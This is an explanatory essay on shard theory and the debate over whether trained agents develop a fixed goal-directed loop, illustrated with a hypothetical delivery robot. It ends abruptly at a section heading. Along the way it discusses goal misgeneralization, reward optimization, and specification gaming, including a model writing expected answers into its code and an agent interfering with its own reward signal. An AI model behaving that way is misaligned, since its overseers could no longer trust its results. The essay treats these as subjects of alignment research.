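# Shard theory of values, and whether learned heuristics can stay aimed at a fixed target when conditions change

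## What it means for a trained agent to be aimed at a target

Shard theory is a hypothesis about how agents that learn from reward come to have values. It holds that such an agent, human or artificial, is a collection of decision-making habits, each active in certain contexts, rather than a machine that pursues a single objective. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) set out the idea in *Shard Theory*, a series of essays on the web forum LessWrong. One critic, Thane Ruthenis (*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, 2022), accepts that such habits form but doubts that they are enough, because a habit that works in one setting can fail in another. In Ruthenis's view, an agent that has to do well across very different surroundings will end up with another part that notices when its habits are failing and re-aims them.

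The disagreement is hard to follow without some machine learning vocabulary, and much of it depends on what people mean by "aimed".

### What reward does to an agent

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. An agent, which may be a robot or a piece of software, observes its surroundings and acts. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. The designers supply a reward function, R for short, that scores what the agent does. A training algorithm then works out which small change to the parameters would make high-scoring actions more likely, makes that change, and starts again. Each such change is a gradient update. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms of this type, the update for a single action is:

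change in θ = α × (reward that followed) × ∇ log π(action | observation)

Here θ stands for the parameters, α for a small step size, and π(action | observation) for the probability the policy assigns to the action. The last term, the gradient, is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest.

Reward enters the formula as a multiplier that scales each update to the network, and nothing in the formula makes the network seek more reward. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) starts from this observation. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, and each press triggers an update. The computations running in the robot at those moments mostly concern trash, such as how to spot it and grip it, so the updates strengthen those computations. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no special reason to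 press it. Turner allows that some agents may come to value reward for itself, but this would need its own explanation because it does not follow from the meaning of "reward". A later note limits the essay to the family of algorithms that includes REINFORCE.

Training can reinforce only behaviours the agent tries, so it is also limited by the agent's exploration. Textbook theorems guarantee that certain algorithms find the best possible policy for R, but they assume the agent keeps trying every available action. Turner remarks that a real machine that did this would soon destroy itself.

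Many capable agents also contain a world model, meaning whatever inside them represents the layout of their surroundings and predicts what will happen next. A world model holds information but doesn't determine what the agent does with it.

### A robot and a mailroom

In an invented example, a company trains a delivery robot in forty office buildings where the mailroom is always at the end of the corridor. The reward R is 1 when a parcel crosses the mailroom's threshold and 0 otherwise. After a few weeks the robot delivers every parcel. It may have learned to find the mailroom, or it may have learned to go to the end of the corridor. Both rules produce the same movements in these buildings and earn the same reward, so the company can't tell from the scores which one the robot learned. Which rule it learns depends on other things, such as which is easier for the network to represent and which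 it happened to find first.

Then the company installs the robot in a forty-first building, where the mailroom is halfway along the corridor and a fire exit is at the end. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets later. A robot that learned to find the mailroom still delivers its parcel, but one that learned to go to the end of the corridor steers round carts, waits for doors to open, and leaves the parcel at the fire exit. This failure is usually called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal after a distribution shift, although training rewarded the right behaviour. The end of the corridor was a proxy, something that coincides with the target in training but may not elsewhere.

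A more accurate world model would not help. The robot could drive past the mailroom even if its model showed the room in the right place, because its steering never depended on that information. More training might not help either. If the company adds buildings like the forty-first to the training set, a robot that always drives to the end scores 0 in each of them, and under the formula above, a reward of zero produces no update. Training can correct the habit only if the robot sometimes tries a door halfway along, by accident or by design.

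The closest published example to this one is in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which describes an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze, where every door in training is red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" lead to the same behaviour in training, but to different behaviour in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. Turner uses the same kind of case to argue against the common inference that training produces agents that pursue reward because it selects for agents that get reward. If the goal is also the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for agents that go to red things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), of Apollo Research and OpenAI, open their work on language models with two real cases of this problem. A game-playing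 agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, and a pneumonia classifier learned to recognize which hospital had taken the X-ray.

### Behaviour, structure and target

We can ask what an agent does, how its decision-making is organised internally, or what it is aimed at. Answering one of these questions settles less about the others than it seems to.

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an "optimizer" only if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. They give a bottle cap as an example of something that is not an optimizer. It keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it does not search for ways to do so; its designer did the searching. Good results alone therefore cannot establish that a system is an optimizer, because that depends on how it works internally.

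An agent's structure is also distinct from its target, and a commenter on Ruthenis's post objected that the post conflated the two. Training might produce an agent with a single top-level goal, a reflex agent, or a bundle of competing control loops. Any of these might be aimed at R itself, at something that merely correlates with R, or at several such things at once.

The mailroom robot illustrates both distinctions. It might run on heuristics alone, where a heuristic is a learned rule that produces a useful action in some contexts without reasoning from a goal, such as "at a door marked MAIL, turn in". Or it might have a planner, which predicts where various routes lead and picks one that ends at its target. If none of the heuristics covers locked doors, the four possible robots behave as follows in the forty-first building.

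| | Aimed at the end of the corridor | Aimed at the mailroom |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristics only | Passes the mailroom and heads for the fire exit; stalls at a locked door | Turns in at the mailroom; stalls at a locked door on the way |
| Planner | Passes the mailroom and finds a detour round a locked door to the fire exit | Reaches the mailroom, by a detour if it meets a locked door |

All four had perfect records in the first forty buildings. The planner aimed at the end of the corridor worries safety researchers most, because it remains skilled after the move but pursues the wrong target.

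It is harder to say in what sense the heuristics-only robot in the right-hand column is aimed at the mailroom. An agent with a planner represents the target somewhere inside it, where an engineer could in principle find it, but a set of heuristics like "at a door marked MAIL, turn in" has no such place. One possible sense comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who define a system's behavioural objective as the objective its behaviour appears to optimize, which one would infer from everything it does. They concede that this is a weak condition, since even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap.

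The dispute has content only under a stricter definition, by which an agent is aimed at a target if its decisions keep bringing the target about across a wide range of situations, including some it has never met. Aim is then a matter of degree and depends on which situations are considered. The robot that turns in at a door marked MAIL is well aimed in buildings with English signs but badly aimed in Lisbon, where the signs are in Portuguese. LessWrong's topic page *Shard Theory* describes shards as "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations", and the question is how wide a range a collection of these can cover when no higher-level part of the agent represents the target. Hubinger and colleagues leave room for either answer. They assume in their paper that internal search gives an agent a coherent objective, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary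 or even sufficient for one.

### The reward function and the intended goal

"Target" can also mean either what the company wants or what it scores. The intended goal, G, is for parcels to reach their addressees intact and on time, but R scores whether a parcel crosses a threshold. A robot that flings parcels through the mailroom door from three metres away gets full marks on R and fails at G, so an agent can be perfectly aimed at R and not at G.

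Hubinger and colleagues define outer alignment as closing the gap between R and G. If a trained agent is itself an optimizer, they define inner alignment as closing the gap between R and the objective the agent uses to choose its actions.

*Two notions of a goal*, a LessWrong essay, disputes the idea that R should resemble G as closely as possible. It distinguishes the states an agent acts to bring about from the "success metric" that shapes it during training, and points out that trainers ultimately care only about whether the agent pursues the states they had in mind. The metric that best produces such an agent may look quite different from the goal. For instance, a company might do better by rewarding its robot for reading door signs.

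Even if Ruthenis's argument succeeds completely, it shows only that sufficiently varied training pushes agents toward R. It leaves open whether R expresses what anybody wanted. Ruthenis also calls aligning such an agent very difficult and predicts that gradient descent would "fail horribly" at it.

### Two things called an outer loop

When the commenter pressed Ruthenis on how an agent could stay pointed at R, Ruthenis answered that it must have an outer loop that "re-aims the entire agent at R" whenever its current habits drift away. The commenter asked which outer loop this was, which was a fair question because "outer loop" has two quite different uses.

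The training loop is the process outside the agent that changes it according to R. For the robot, this is the company's computer, which collects scores and updates the network. The top-level decision loop is a routine inside the agent that runs while the robot is at work and decides which of its abilities to use next. The training loop contains R by construction, because it computes updates from R. The two sides disagree about whether anything inside the robot contains R, or any fixed target at all. The two loops also run at different times. *Two notions of a goal* notes that nearly all present models stop learning at a cut-off, before people use them. In the forty-first building the training loop is no longer running, so any correction has to come from within the robot unless the company restarts training.

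nostalgebraist (2022), in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, named the extreme version of the internal loop. A wrapper-mind is an agent whose whole decision-making is governed by one fixed goal at the top level. The goal sits outside everything else in the mind and directs it, and nothing the agent learns can revise the goal. Such an agent might play excellent chess by means of a routine devoted to winning at chess. The top-level goal contributes nothing to the quality of the moves and only determines when playing chess is worthwhile.

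A re-aiming loop is any mechanism, inside or outside the agent, that detects heuristics that no longer serve the target and corrects them. This is a weaker and more general condition than being a wrapper-mind. A wrapper-mind would have such a loop, since its top level has reason to drop any habit that stops serving the goal, but other agents can have one too. If a tenant complains about parcels at the fire exit and the company retrains the robot in response, the tenant and the company together form a re-aiming loop. A routine in the robot that checks for pigeonholes before it sets a parcel down, and searches for them if it finds none, is also a re-aiming loop in a small way. That robot has no master goal, only an extra habit that checks the others. The routine also adds a new weakness, because any room with pigeonholes will pass the check.

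### How the dispute arose

The argument took shape between June and December 2022 on LessWrong and its sister site for alignment researchers, the Alignment Forum. On 10 June the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist posted *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, a question about artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). nostalgebraist observed that humans became very capable without a fixed top-level goal. The replies already contained the main positions. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that unstable goals tend to become stable, because an agent that keeps the same goals has more influence over the future than one that keeps changing them. Quintin Pope replied that the values of real learning systems vary with the situation and keep changing as the systems meet new situations. *Wrapper-minds are the enemy* followed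 on 17 June. On 14 July Pope, Turner, Charles Foster and Logan Smith began the *Shard Theory* series, which came to include Turner's essay on reward later that month and Pope and Turner's main statement, *The shard theory of human values*, on 4 September. Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published an objection in October. On 28 December Ruthenis published a defence of wrapper-minds, which granted that shards are a real stage in an agent's development but argued that training continues past it.

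## The shard view of trained agents

Shard theory began as an account of human values. Pope and Turner argued that human learning is the only known process that reliably produces agents who care about things in the world, including each other, so anyone who wants to give a machine values should study how people acquire theirs. Their main statement of the theory, from September 2022, defines a value as any influence on decisions that operates in some contexts. This includes a liking for doughnuts, but calling that a value sounds odd, so they call it a doughnut shard.

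### How a baby comes to want juice

Suppose a baby's genes build a simple circuit that releases reward when she is hungry and her taste buds detect sugar. She picks up a pouch of apple juice and sips from it, and the circuit fires. Her brain then strengthens the recent computations that led to the reward. Identifying those computations is called credit assignment, and in an artificial network trained with REINFORCE, the gradient does this.

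At first only a reflex gets stronger, something like "if there is a juice pouch in the middle of the visual field, move an arm toward it". The baby has no mental picture of the room yet, so she can't behave differently when juice is behind her.

Meanwhile, her brain is learning to predict what she will see and feel next, and this produces a rudimentary world model. Suppose the model represents some juice behind her, and she happens to turn around. She sees the pouch, her old reflex makes her grab it, and she drinks. Credit assignment strengthens the grabbing and also the turning, the latter for situations in which her model represents juice behind her. After many repetitions, the turning habit depends on where she believes the juice is, even when she can't see it.

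Planning develops through the same process. A brain that predicts what it will see next must already predict the effects of its own movements. A rule such as "if this movement is predicted to bring juice into view, make it" uses those predictions, and reward strengthens the rule when it works. The baby now has a juice shard, a set of learned computations that activate in certain contexts and push her decisions toward what earlier rewards reinforced in such contexts. She is forming others around toys and friendly adults. Her shards compete and combine to determine what she does, and together they make up her shard economy.

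Pope and Turner estimate that most shards are optimizers only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat is one, and that shards share a single world model. Shards are also loosely defined. A person's family shard might include one computation that favours whatever makes the family happy and another that favours whatever makes their mother proud, and these can conflict.

The baby ends up wanting juice because the computations that ran before each reward dealt with pouches and where to find them. None dealt with the sugar circuit, which she knows nothing about, so nothing aimed at the circuit got stronger. As an adult, she may learn that a wire in her brain could fire that circuit all day. Her world model correctly predicts that she would drink less juice with the wire, so her juice shard weighs against having it implanted. Pope and Turner offer this as one reason most people don't want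 to wirehead, the alignment literature's term for stimulating one's own reward circuits directly.

### Bids and contexts

A baby who turns toward the juice, then back to a friendly adult, then back to the juice gets neither. Pope and Turner expect learning to remove this sort of dithering, and they describe whatever process combines the shards as "bidding". The word suggests an auction, but a bid here is only a push on a probability: when the juice shard is active, plans that the world model expects to end in juice become more likely. Leon Lang, who wrote an analysis of the theory in January 2023 while on a training programme for alignment researchers, described how this might look in a neural network. Each active shard adds something to the score of each possible action, and the network's last layer turns the totals into probabilities:

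π(a | x) ∝ exp( s₁(a, x) + s₂(a, x) + … + sₙ(a, x) )

Here x is the context, a is an action, and sᵢ is what shard i adds to the action's score. A shard that the context doesn't trigger adds roughly nothing. Lang was agnostic about whether real networks work like this and thought researchers should look inside some to find out. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who published a summary and critique in December 2022, noted that the theory doesn't specify what form the bids take, how much weight each shard has or how the planner works.

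Brains may contain something similar. A reader of Pope and Turner's essay gave the example of the lamprey, a parasitic fish that the neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet describes in *The Hungry Brain*. Separate regions of its brain each handle one behaviour, such as fleeing a predator or clamping onto a rock. Each region sends a signal whose strength depends on the circumstances, and a structure called the striatum lets only the strongest through. The parallel supports the idea that behaviours compete, but it is weaker evidence about learning, since many of a lamprey's behaviours are presumably inborn.

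Pope told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP in June 2023 that a context can be a person's own state of mind rather than a place. For example, someone might have a shard that activates when they notice themselves thinking rudely and steers their next thought elsewhere.

The theory uses this dependence on context to explain choices that look inconsistent, such as when people hide their Oreos from themselves. If they attached fixed values to eating an Oreo and to being fit, they could weigh the two and act, and hiding the packet would achieve nothing. According to Pope, one set of shards is active when they think about their health in the abstract, and another when an Oreo is in front of them. The first set can influence whether they end up in front of an Oreo at all. Pope and Turner give the same explanation for why people avoid the sweets aisle in a supermarket.

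Pope and Turner also apply the idea to kindness. Most people would ruin a pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, yet few send the price of the shoes to save a child far away. On their account, people have mostly been rewarded for helping children face to face, so the shard those rewards built is most active in that setting. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, many ordinary people obeyed an experimenter who told them to give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. Pope and Turner trace this to years of reinforcement for obeying parents and teachers, and note that the rate of obedience varied greatly when the setting changed.

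All of these explanations came after the facts, and Pope and Turner acknowledge their limits. They say they could not have predicted Milgram's obedience rate. They have no satisfying explanation for why people who prefer $500 soon to $505 slightly later will wait for the $505 when both payments are far off. They also found an experiment on sunk costs in pigeons whose results seem to contradict their explanation of that bias.

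Filan raised a harder case, his own veganism. When he looks at a menu, an abstract principle determines what he orders, even though the food is more or less in front of him. Pope answered that this is unusual but possible, and suggested that people learn a preference for symmetry among their moral beliefs, which can then extend to animals. The answer is reasonable, but if a shard can be active in nearly every context and override the others, an agent with one such shard would behave much like an agent with a single fixed goal.

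Pope doubts that all of an agent's shards would merge into one utility function, meaning a single scale on which the agent ranks all outcomes. He told Filan that he used to expect shards to make every trade that benefited them both until the agent behaved as if it had one consistent set of preferences. He came to think that this would take too much computation. To weight its shards correctly, the agent would have to predict every context it will meet and which shards each would activate, and any error in those predictions would make the weights wrong. The agent's internal scores are also poor targets for maximization. Pope compared them to a classifier for positive sentiment that researchers trained on 200 examples and attached to a language model. It steers the model's writing well enough, but the text with the highest possible score would probably be gibberish. These are good reasons to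 doubt an exact merger, but they don't rule out an approximate one that takes less computation, and that might be enough to keep the agent on target.

### Genes and the blank slate

The juice story rests on three assumptions about the brain: its cortex starts out largely random at the fine scale, it learns by predicting its own inputs, and it learns from reward. Pope and Turner infer from the first assumption that genes can't directly wire a person to fear death, for example, because the concept of death forms in different neurons in different people and hasn't formed at all in some small children. Genes would have to act through cruder things they can specify, such as which tastes are rewarding.

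Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected in October 2022 that shard theory is close to a blank-slate theory and the evidence is against it. In studies of twins, adopted children and whole genomes, political, religious and moral values are moderately heritable, while a shared upbringing explains rather little. Miller argued that if shard theory were right, genetic influence should fade as experience accumulates, but the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise with age.

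Pope replied that the theory was never meant to deny this. He roughly expects genes to account for about half the variation in any trait, including values, and the theory concerns how they do it. Steve Byrnes, whose writing on the brain Pope relies on, added that people with similar inborn reward circuits should drift toward similar lives as they get older and have more to choose from, which would explain the rise in heritability with age. These replies deal with the statistics, because heritability measures how much of the variation between people goes with genetic differences, not how genes produce it. The explanations of particular values are weaker. When Filan asked how reward circuits could make someone religious, Pope guessed that genes might affect how rewarding a person finds awe. The answer matters less for artificial agents. Chan observes that an AI starts training much blanker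 than a baby, so the theory could be right about AIs even if it is wrong about people.

### Reward as a chisel

The central text on machines is Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner compares a reward that shapes an agent without becoming its goal to a chisel that cuts grooves into the agent's thinking. Because a reward need not resemble the values it produces, Turner concludes that designers should stop looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximize and instead ask which computations each reward will strengthen.

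The claim depends on a fairly strict definition. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. In the essay's example, it would take the reward of eating pizza and skip the pizza. An agent that gets plenty of reward because it likes pizza doesn't qualify. Reward optimizers can exist on this view. For example, if a person already eats while thinking how rewarding the pizza will be, credit assignment will strengthen that thought too. But Turner argued that an agent early in training has no particular reason to have such thoughts. If it puts away trash in a blue room, it could just as easily learn to do so in order to see a blue wall, which nobody expects.

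Turner admits in a footnote that people don't fit this picture perfectly. If they could have either pizza or the pleasure of eating it, but not both, most would choose the pleasure unless they were very hungry. Turner takes this to mean that people care about things in the world and also, weakly, about experience for its own sake.

Chan thinks that the essay underrates selection, because training favours agents that score well. When training covers only a few tasks, many features correlate with reward, and an agent can do well by pursuing any of them. As the range of tasks grows, fewer features correlate with reward in all of them, and agents that pursue the wrong ones lose out to agents that pursue some representation of reward itself.

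In the comments on Chan's post, Turner replied with a story about a gunsmith who understands natural selection but no biology. The gunsmith reasons that wolves will evolve sniper rifles because the rifles would give them an enormous advantage. The advantage would be real, but no series of mutations would produce the rifles. Exploration limits gradient updates in a similar way. If a glitch in the strategy game StarCraft gave a million points for a particular sequence of 300 precise actions, training would "select" for using it in Chan's sense, but no agent would find it in any realistic amount of time.

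That is a good answer to anyone who reasons from selection alone. It is weaker against Chan's version, which requires only that the agent can stumble on some crude idea of "whatever scores well here", and that is much easier to find than a 300-step glitch. Turner grants part of the point in his essay. With a broad curriculum of mazes and sonnets, every task might reinforce thinking about reward, while each maze-solving or sonnet-writing habit would be reinforced only by its own task. But he adds that the same training also favours agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

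The argument has other limits besides its restriction to algorithms like REINFORCE. Turner accepted that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a maximizer of reward, would maximize reward. Turner also guessed that whether an agent aims at reward depends on how much of its computation is search at run time, since a program that searches for the action with the highest predicted reward is literally aiming at reward. The pseudonymous writer gwern thinks the exceptions outnumber the cases where the argument holds. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong in October 2024, reports gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle when this is true.

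Language models raise a separate problem because they read a large amount of text, some of it about AI systems and reward, before reinforcement learning begins. In December 2025, Turner withdrew the argument that thoughts about reward would come too late for training to strengthen them. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022, but still does not think it will appear spontaneously. Turner also distinguishes reward optimization from specification gaming, in which a model satisfies a test in an unintended way, such as by writing the expected answers into its code. One commenter asked why the distinction matters in practice, since a model in use normally has no reward signal to seize and the two kinds of agent would mostly do the same things. The distinction matters for predicting what a model would do in new conditions, and experiments on reward-seeking need to test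 models in those conditions.

### Nine claims that can be judged separately

By the end of 2022, "shard theory" covered so much that asking whether someone agreed with it was not very informative. Chan divided it into nine theses and gave an opinion on each.

| Thesis | Chan's opinion |
|---|---|
| 1. Shards are a good model of what agents are made of | Wants more detailed models of agents, but doubts that shards are the right unit |
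| 2. Shards mostly concern things in the agent's world model, and only rarely raw sensation or reward | Agrees that capable agents have world models |
| 3. Active shards bid for plans in ways that reinforcement has shaped | Agrees that reinforcement shapes an agent's internals, but finds the details missing |
| 4. The reward function is a poor model of what the agent pursues | Partly true, but reward is still a decent first approximation |
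| 5. Shards that plan ahead will take control | Expects agents to become more coherent, by whatever route |
| 6. Values depend heavily on the order of experience and little on the network's architecture | Accepts some dependence on order; confused about architecture |
| 7. Designers can reliably shape final values through the schedule of rewards | Possible in principle, hard in practice |
| 8. Goal misgeneralization is not a separate problem for alignment | Sympathetic, but finds the split between inner and outer alignment useful |
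| 9. The theory describes human values well | Leaves this to specialists; does not recognize it from experience |

A reader can accept the fourth thesis, that an agent often ends up pursuing something other than reward, and reject the seventh, that designers can choose what it pursues. Chan doubts the seventh because of experiments on tiny networks trained to add numbers on a clock face. These networks solve the problem by turning numbers into waves, and networks with the same design and data settled on different frequencies when only their random starting values differed. The number of frequencies also varied with the design. One small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, used three to five main frequencies, while a simpler network used up to fifty. If that much varies in a toy problem, it may be hard to predict the values of a large agent from its schedule of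 rewards.

Pope interprets the evidence on training more hopefully. In a note added to the AXRP transcript, he cites work showing that image classifiers with different designs learned to recognize the same pictures in much the same order. The two findings are compatible, since networks could learn the same skills in the same order and still carry them out differently internally. It is still unclear which of these findings matters for values when conditions change.

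Lang divided the claims differently, listing six that don't mention shards and four that do. Lang accepted only two without reservation, both from the first group: that alignment researchers should study how people acquire values, and that the whole course of training, including what the agent happens to try, determines how it behaves. The most speculative claim about shards, which comes from Turner's proposal for training an AI to value diamonds, is that an advanced agent's shards might eventually stop conflicting and act on a single utility function, which could give the agent one fixed target.

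### Whether it is a theory

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, has called shard theory neither a theory nor even a hypothesis. He thinks it mostly restates what many machine learning researchers already assume, that a neural network is a set of heuristics. To him, the interesting question is how heuristics combine into larger parts that pursue goals more and more deliberately, an old idea that Marvin Minsky explored in *The Society of Mind*. Ngo thinks the theory's advocates avoid this question because they are so intent on rebutting the picture of an AI as a rational maximizer. Another commenter was friendlier but saw the same gap, that the theory doesn't explain how rules like "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it" become shards that negotiate like rational agents.

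Lang objects more narrowly to applying the theory to artificial agents. For people, the theory is at least a claim about how the brain learns. But everyone already knows that training shaped the computations inside an artificial agent, so calling some of them shards names them without adding any predictions.

Turner agreed that there is a substantial gap in the middle and explained that burnout set in before the series got past the introductory material. But Turner disputed that the idea is only "assume heuristics". Researchers who say that usually mean a collection of shallow statistical tricks, whereas Turner meant heuristics that interlock, build on each other in a certain order and gradually add up to intelligence. Turner had also decided that experiments would be more useful than more essays, and later cited a study of a maze-solving network as evidence that real systems contain several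 shards tied to different situations.

Pope and Turner had already tried to show that the theory rules things out. Their example was the claim that people become timid when tall sunflowers surround them. A shard needs a history of reinforcement, and nobody has been rewarded for being timid near sunflowers, so the theory implies that the claim is false. This test is too easy, because everyone already knows the answer. When a reader asked how romantic jealousy could grow out of simple reward circuits, the reply began with "I don't know", then sketched a possible explanation based on imitation and the experience of being left alone. Nobody has recorded the rewards that shaped a human being, so some explanation of this kind will nearly always be available, and to that extent Ngo's charge is fair.

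An artificial agent's training history is recorded, so sharper tests are possible. Turner has proposed one for the claim about reward. The claim would fail if someone showed that a system trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and not told to maximize reward, chose a higher reward signal over finishing the task more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks, and interfered with the signal itself to get it.

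Researchers could test the claim about context with the delivery robot. The company's logs show the situations in which the robot earned its rewards. If the shard view is right, the pull toward the mailroom should be strongest in similar situations and weaker in unfamiliar ones, where other habits should sometimes override it. It would count against the view if the robot sought the mailroom just as persistently in a hospital or on a ship, and if a single change to one place in its network redirected it everywhere.

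Pope described on AXRP an animal experiment that comes close to a counterexample. Experimenters sprayed extremely salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. When the experimenters then injected them with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, the rats went straight to the sprayer and tried to get salt from it, although all their experiences with it had been unpleasant. Pope and Byrnes think the rats' genes set up a predictor of saltiness, and an inborn rule makes whatever the predictor points to attractive when the body lacks salt. Filan remarked that this is more than simple reinforcement, and Pope agreed that the genome must contain such conditional rules for needs that would kill an animal before it could learn to meet them. A network trained from scratch has no such rules unless its designers put them in. If such a network reversed a trained habit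 when it first met a new need, its history of rewards would explain the reversal poorly, and a goal represented inside it would explain it better.

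## The argument that varied environments require a loop that re-aims the heuristics

Ruthenis thinks that training across very different environments will eventually give an agent a represented goal, because nothing else would keep the agent scoring well. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* starts with the claim that each correction in training tends to leave less to correct, so training moves toward agents that already earn high reward and need few further changes.

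In a set of similar office buildings, a bundle of heuristics may be such an agent. Ruthenis grants that heuristics are faster than reasoning from a goal and often just as good, that a calculator needs no goal at all, and that a whole shard economy can be a strong proxy for R. The trouble starts when an agent moves between very different environments and sometimes lands in one it has never seen. Step by step, the argument runs like this:

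1. Any fixed set of heuristics, taken together, serves some proxy for the target.
2. If the environments vary enough, the proxy comes apart from the target in at least one of them.
3. The agent scores badly there, and training corrects whatever led it astray.
4. The corrections stop only when the agent does well in every environment, including unfamiliar ones.
5. An agent can do that only if it represents the target and pursues it directly.

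Training that is varied enough therefore produces an agent that pursues the target itself. Ruthenis calls the last step "almost tautologically true", which is both a strength and a weakness. If "varied enough" means varied enough to rule out every proxy, of course none remains, but whether any real training set is that varied is still an open question.

### Five hundred buildings

A proxy seems unlikely to last when training covers many buildings. Suppose the delivery company trains its robot in 500 buildings, and the end of the corridor is the right place in 99 per cent of buildings generally. If each building is an independent draw, the chance that this proxy works in all 500 is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 per cent, so even a proxy this reliable will almost certainly fail somewhere in training.

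This calculation shows less than it seems to because it assumes the buildings are independent. If one firm designed all 500, a proxy that works in one of them probably works in the rest, and the chance of a perfect record could be close to 99 per cent. The calculation also covers a single proxy picked in advance, whereas a network could learn any of a great many. Out of 10,000 unrelated proxies that each work in 99 per cent of buildings, about 66 would work in all 500 by chance. Another 500 buildings would probably eliminate those too, so variety helps, but only if the new buildings really differ from the old ones.

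The calculation also doesn't show that training will replace a failed proxy with the target. Such a proxy fails in about five buildings out of 500, which reduces the robot's reward by 1 per cent. Training might instead add an exception for each of the five, which would still leave the robot with a set of heuristics.

### When the rules no longer fit in memory

Ruthenis found a better argument in the comments under the essay, after a commenter asked why anyone should care about an idealized training process with unlimited variety. An agent's memory is limited, so it can't keep adding exceptions forever. If the environment is complex enough, a set of heuristics that covers everything won't fit in memory. The agent then has to make new heuristics at run time for situations its stored ones don't cover, and training has to build the machinery that makes them.

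This machinery is the heuristic generator. If the company sends its robot to a hospital, the robot's rules about office corridors may all be useless there, but a robot with a generator could watch for a while and come up with the rule "follow the porter with the post trolley". Ruthenis calls an agent that can do this autonomous, and regards the ability as more or less the same as general intelligence. On this view, training that isn't varied enough to produce a generator will never produce an AGI, so the argument doesn't cover simpler agents that rely on stored rules.

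Stored rules seem unlikely to cover every context an agent could meet. Thirty yes-or-no features, such as whether a door is open or a sign is in English, combine into 2³⁰ contexts, or about 1.07 billion. An agent with a million rules, each covering one context, would cover about 0.1 per cent of them.

However, a real heuristic covers far more than one context. A rule that mentions only ten of the thirty features applies whatever the other twenty are, so it covers 2²⁰ (about a million) contexts, and 1,024 such rules could cover the whole space. Memory runs out only if the right action depends on many features at once, in ways that no short rule captures. Some tasks are like that, but we can't identify them from the number of contexts alone. Even where memory does run out, it follows only that the agent must work out some of its actions on the spot, and those actions could serve any goal.

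Ruthenis argues that the generator comes to serve the target in particular because training improves it only when what it makes leads to reward. In his example, an agent that plays a boat-racing game uses its generator to find ways to win the race in one episode and ways to steer prettier loops in another. Only the first use leads to reward, so training strengthens both the generator and the agent's tendency to use it for winning. After many episodes, the generator could be useful for almost anything, but the agent uses it only for things that help it win.

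The argument depends on reward being the main source of improvement. Ruthenis agreed that if an agent could learn early on to improve by its own standards, whatever the reward, there would be no strong pressure to point the generator in one direction, and said this would be a reason to move toward the ordinary shard view.

Ruthenis also argues that the generator must rank above the shards. Suppose the hospital robot has just made its rule about the porter, but still has a strong habit, built up over thousands of deliveries, of heading for the end of the corridor. If the rule and the habit bid against each other, the habit will probably win and the rule will be useless. The generator therefore has to be able to suppress or edit shards that worked before the move but now misdirect the agent, which makes it a full re-aiming loop.

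The argument from memory says less about structure than the original essay did. Ruthenis was undecided about what the generator would look like inside. It might be a fixed wrapper around everything else, or something that emerges from the shard economy, and Ruthenis expected the truth to be messier than either. By the end of the discussion, the requirement of "sufficient diversity" had also become more concrete. Any of three conditions might be enough:

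- The agent sometimes finds itself in situations that are possible but rare in its training.
- The environment gradually changes during an episode, so that the agent has to keep itself on target as it goes.
- The environment is too complex for the agent's memory, so that the agent can store good heuristics for only part of it and must work out new ones whenever it leaves that part.

These are conditions that an experimenter could create, which makes the claim easier to test than one about unlimited variety.

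### The goal behind the rewards

The essay describes the target as R, which makes it sound as if Ruthenis expects agents to seize their own reward signals. In the comments, Ruthenis rejected that reading and said the target was G, a natural goal that the rewards imply. If a racing game rewards only winning, G is "win the race". Ruthenis imagined training an agent on stranger and stranger versions of the game, in which the boat is a spaceship, or the agent wins by designing the fastest boat or training the best pilot. Only winning earns reward in all of them, and each new version rules out some other goal that had previously coincided with winning.

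Ruthenis gives a similar account of an agent that learned to navigate mazes containing cheese, but pursued something correlated with the cheese. Ruthenis expects sufficiently varied training to move such an agent toward finding cheese rather than getting reward. If the agent also had a heuristic generator, it could enter a labyrinth with impossible geometry and alien cheese, figure out what counted as cheese there, and get it.

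This version is more plausible than one about reward signals, but it makes the target harder to identify. Ruthenis's G matches the intended goal only if the rewards are well designed, and in Ruthenis's example, the racing game CoastRunners, they were not. Ruthenis first assumed that the agent was rewarded for winning, then added in a footnote that it was apparently rewarded for smashing into particular objects. Even perfectly varied training with those rewards would produce an agent whose goal is to smash into those objects.

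The rewards may also not imply any single goal. If winning earned a reward in some races and a punishment in others, depending on irrelevant details, the shortest description of the pattern would be the reward function itself. Ruthenis thinks human rewards are varied enough that hedonism is a tolerable summary of them, and expects realistic systems to end up with several natural goals. An agent with several goals has to weigh them against each other, and the argument from variety doesn't determine the weights.

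### Scarcity and rival goals

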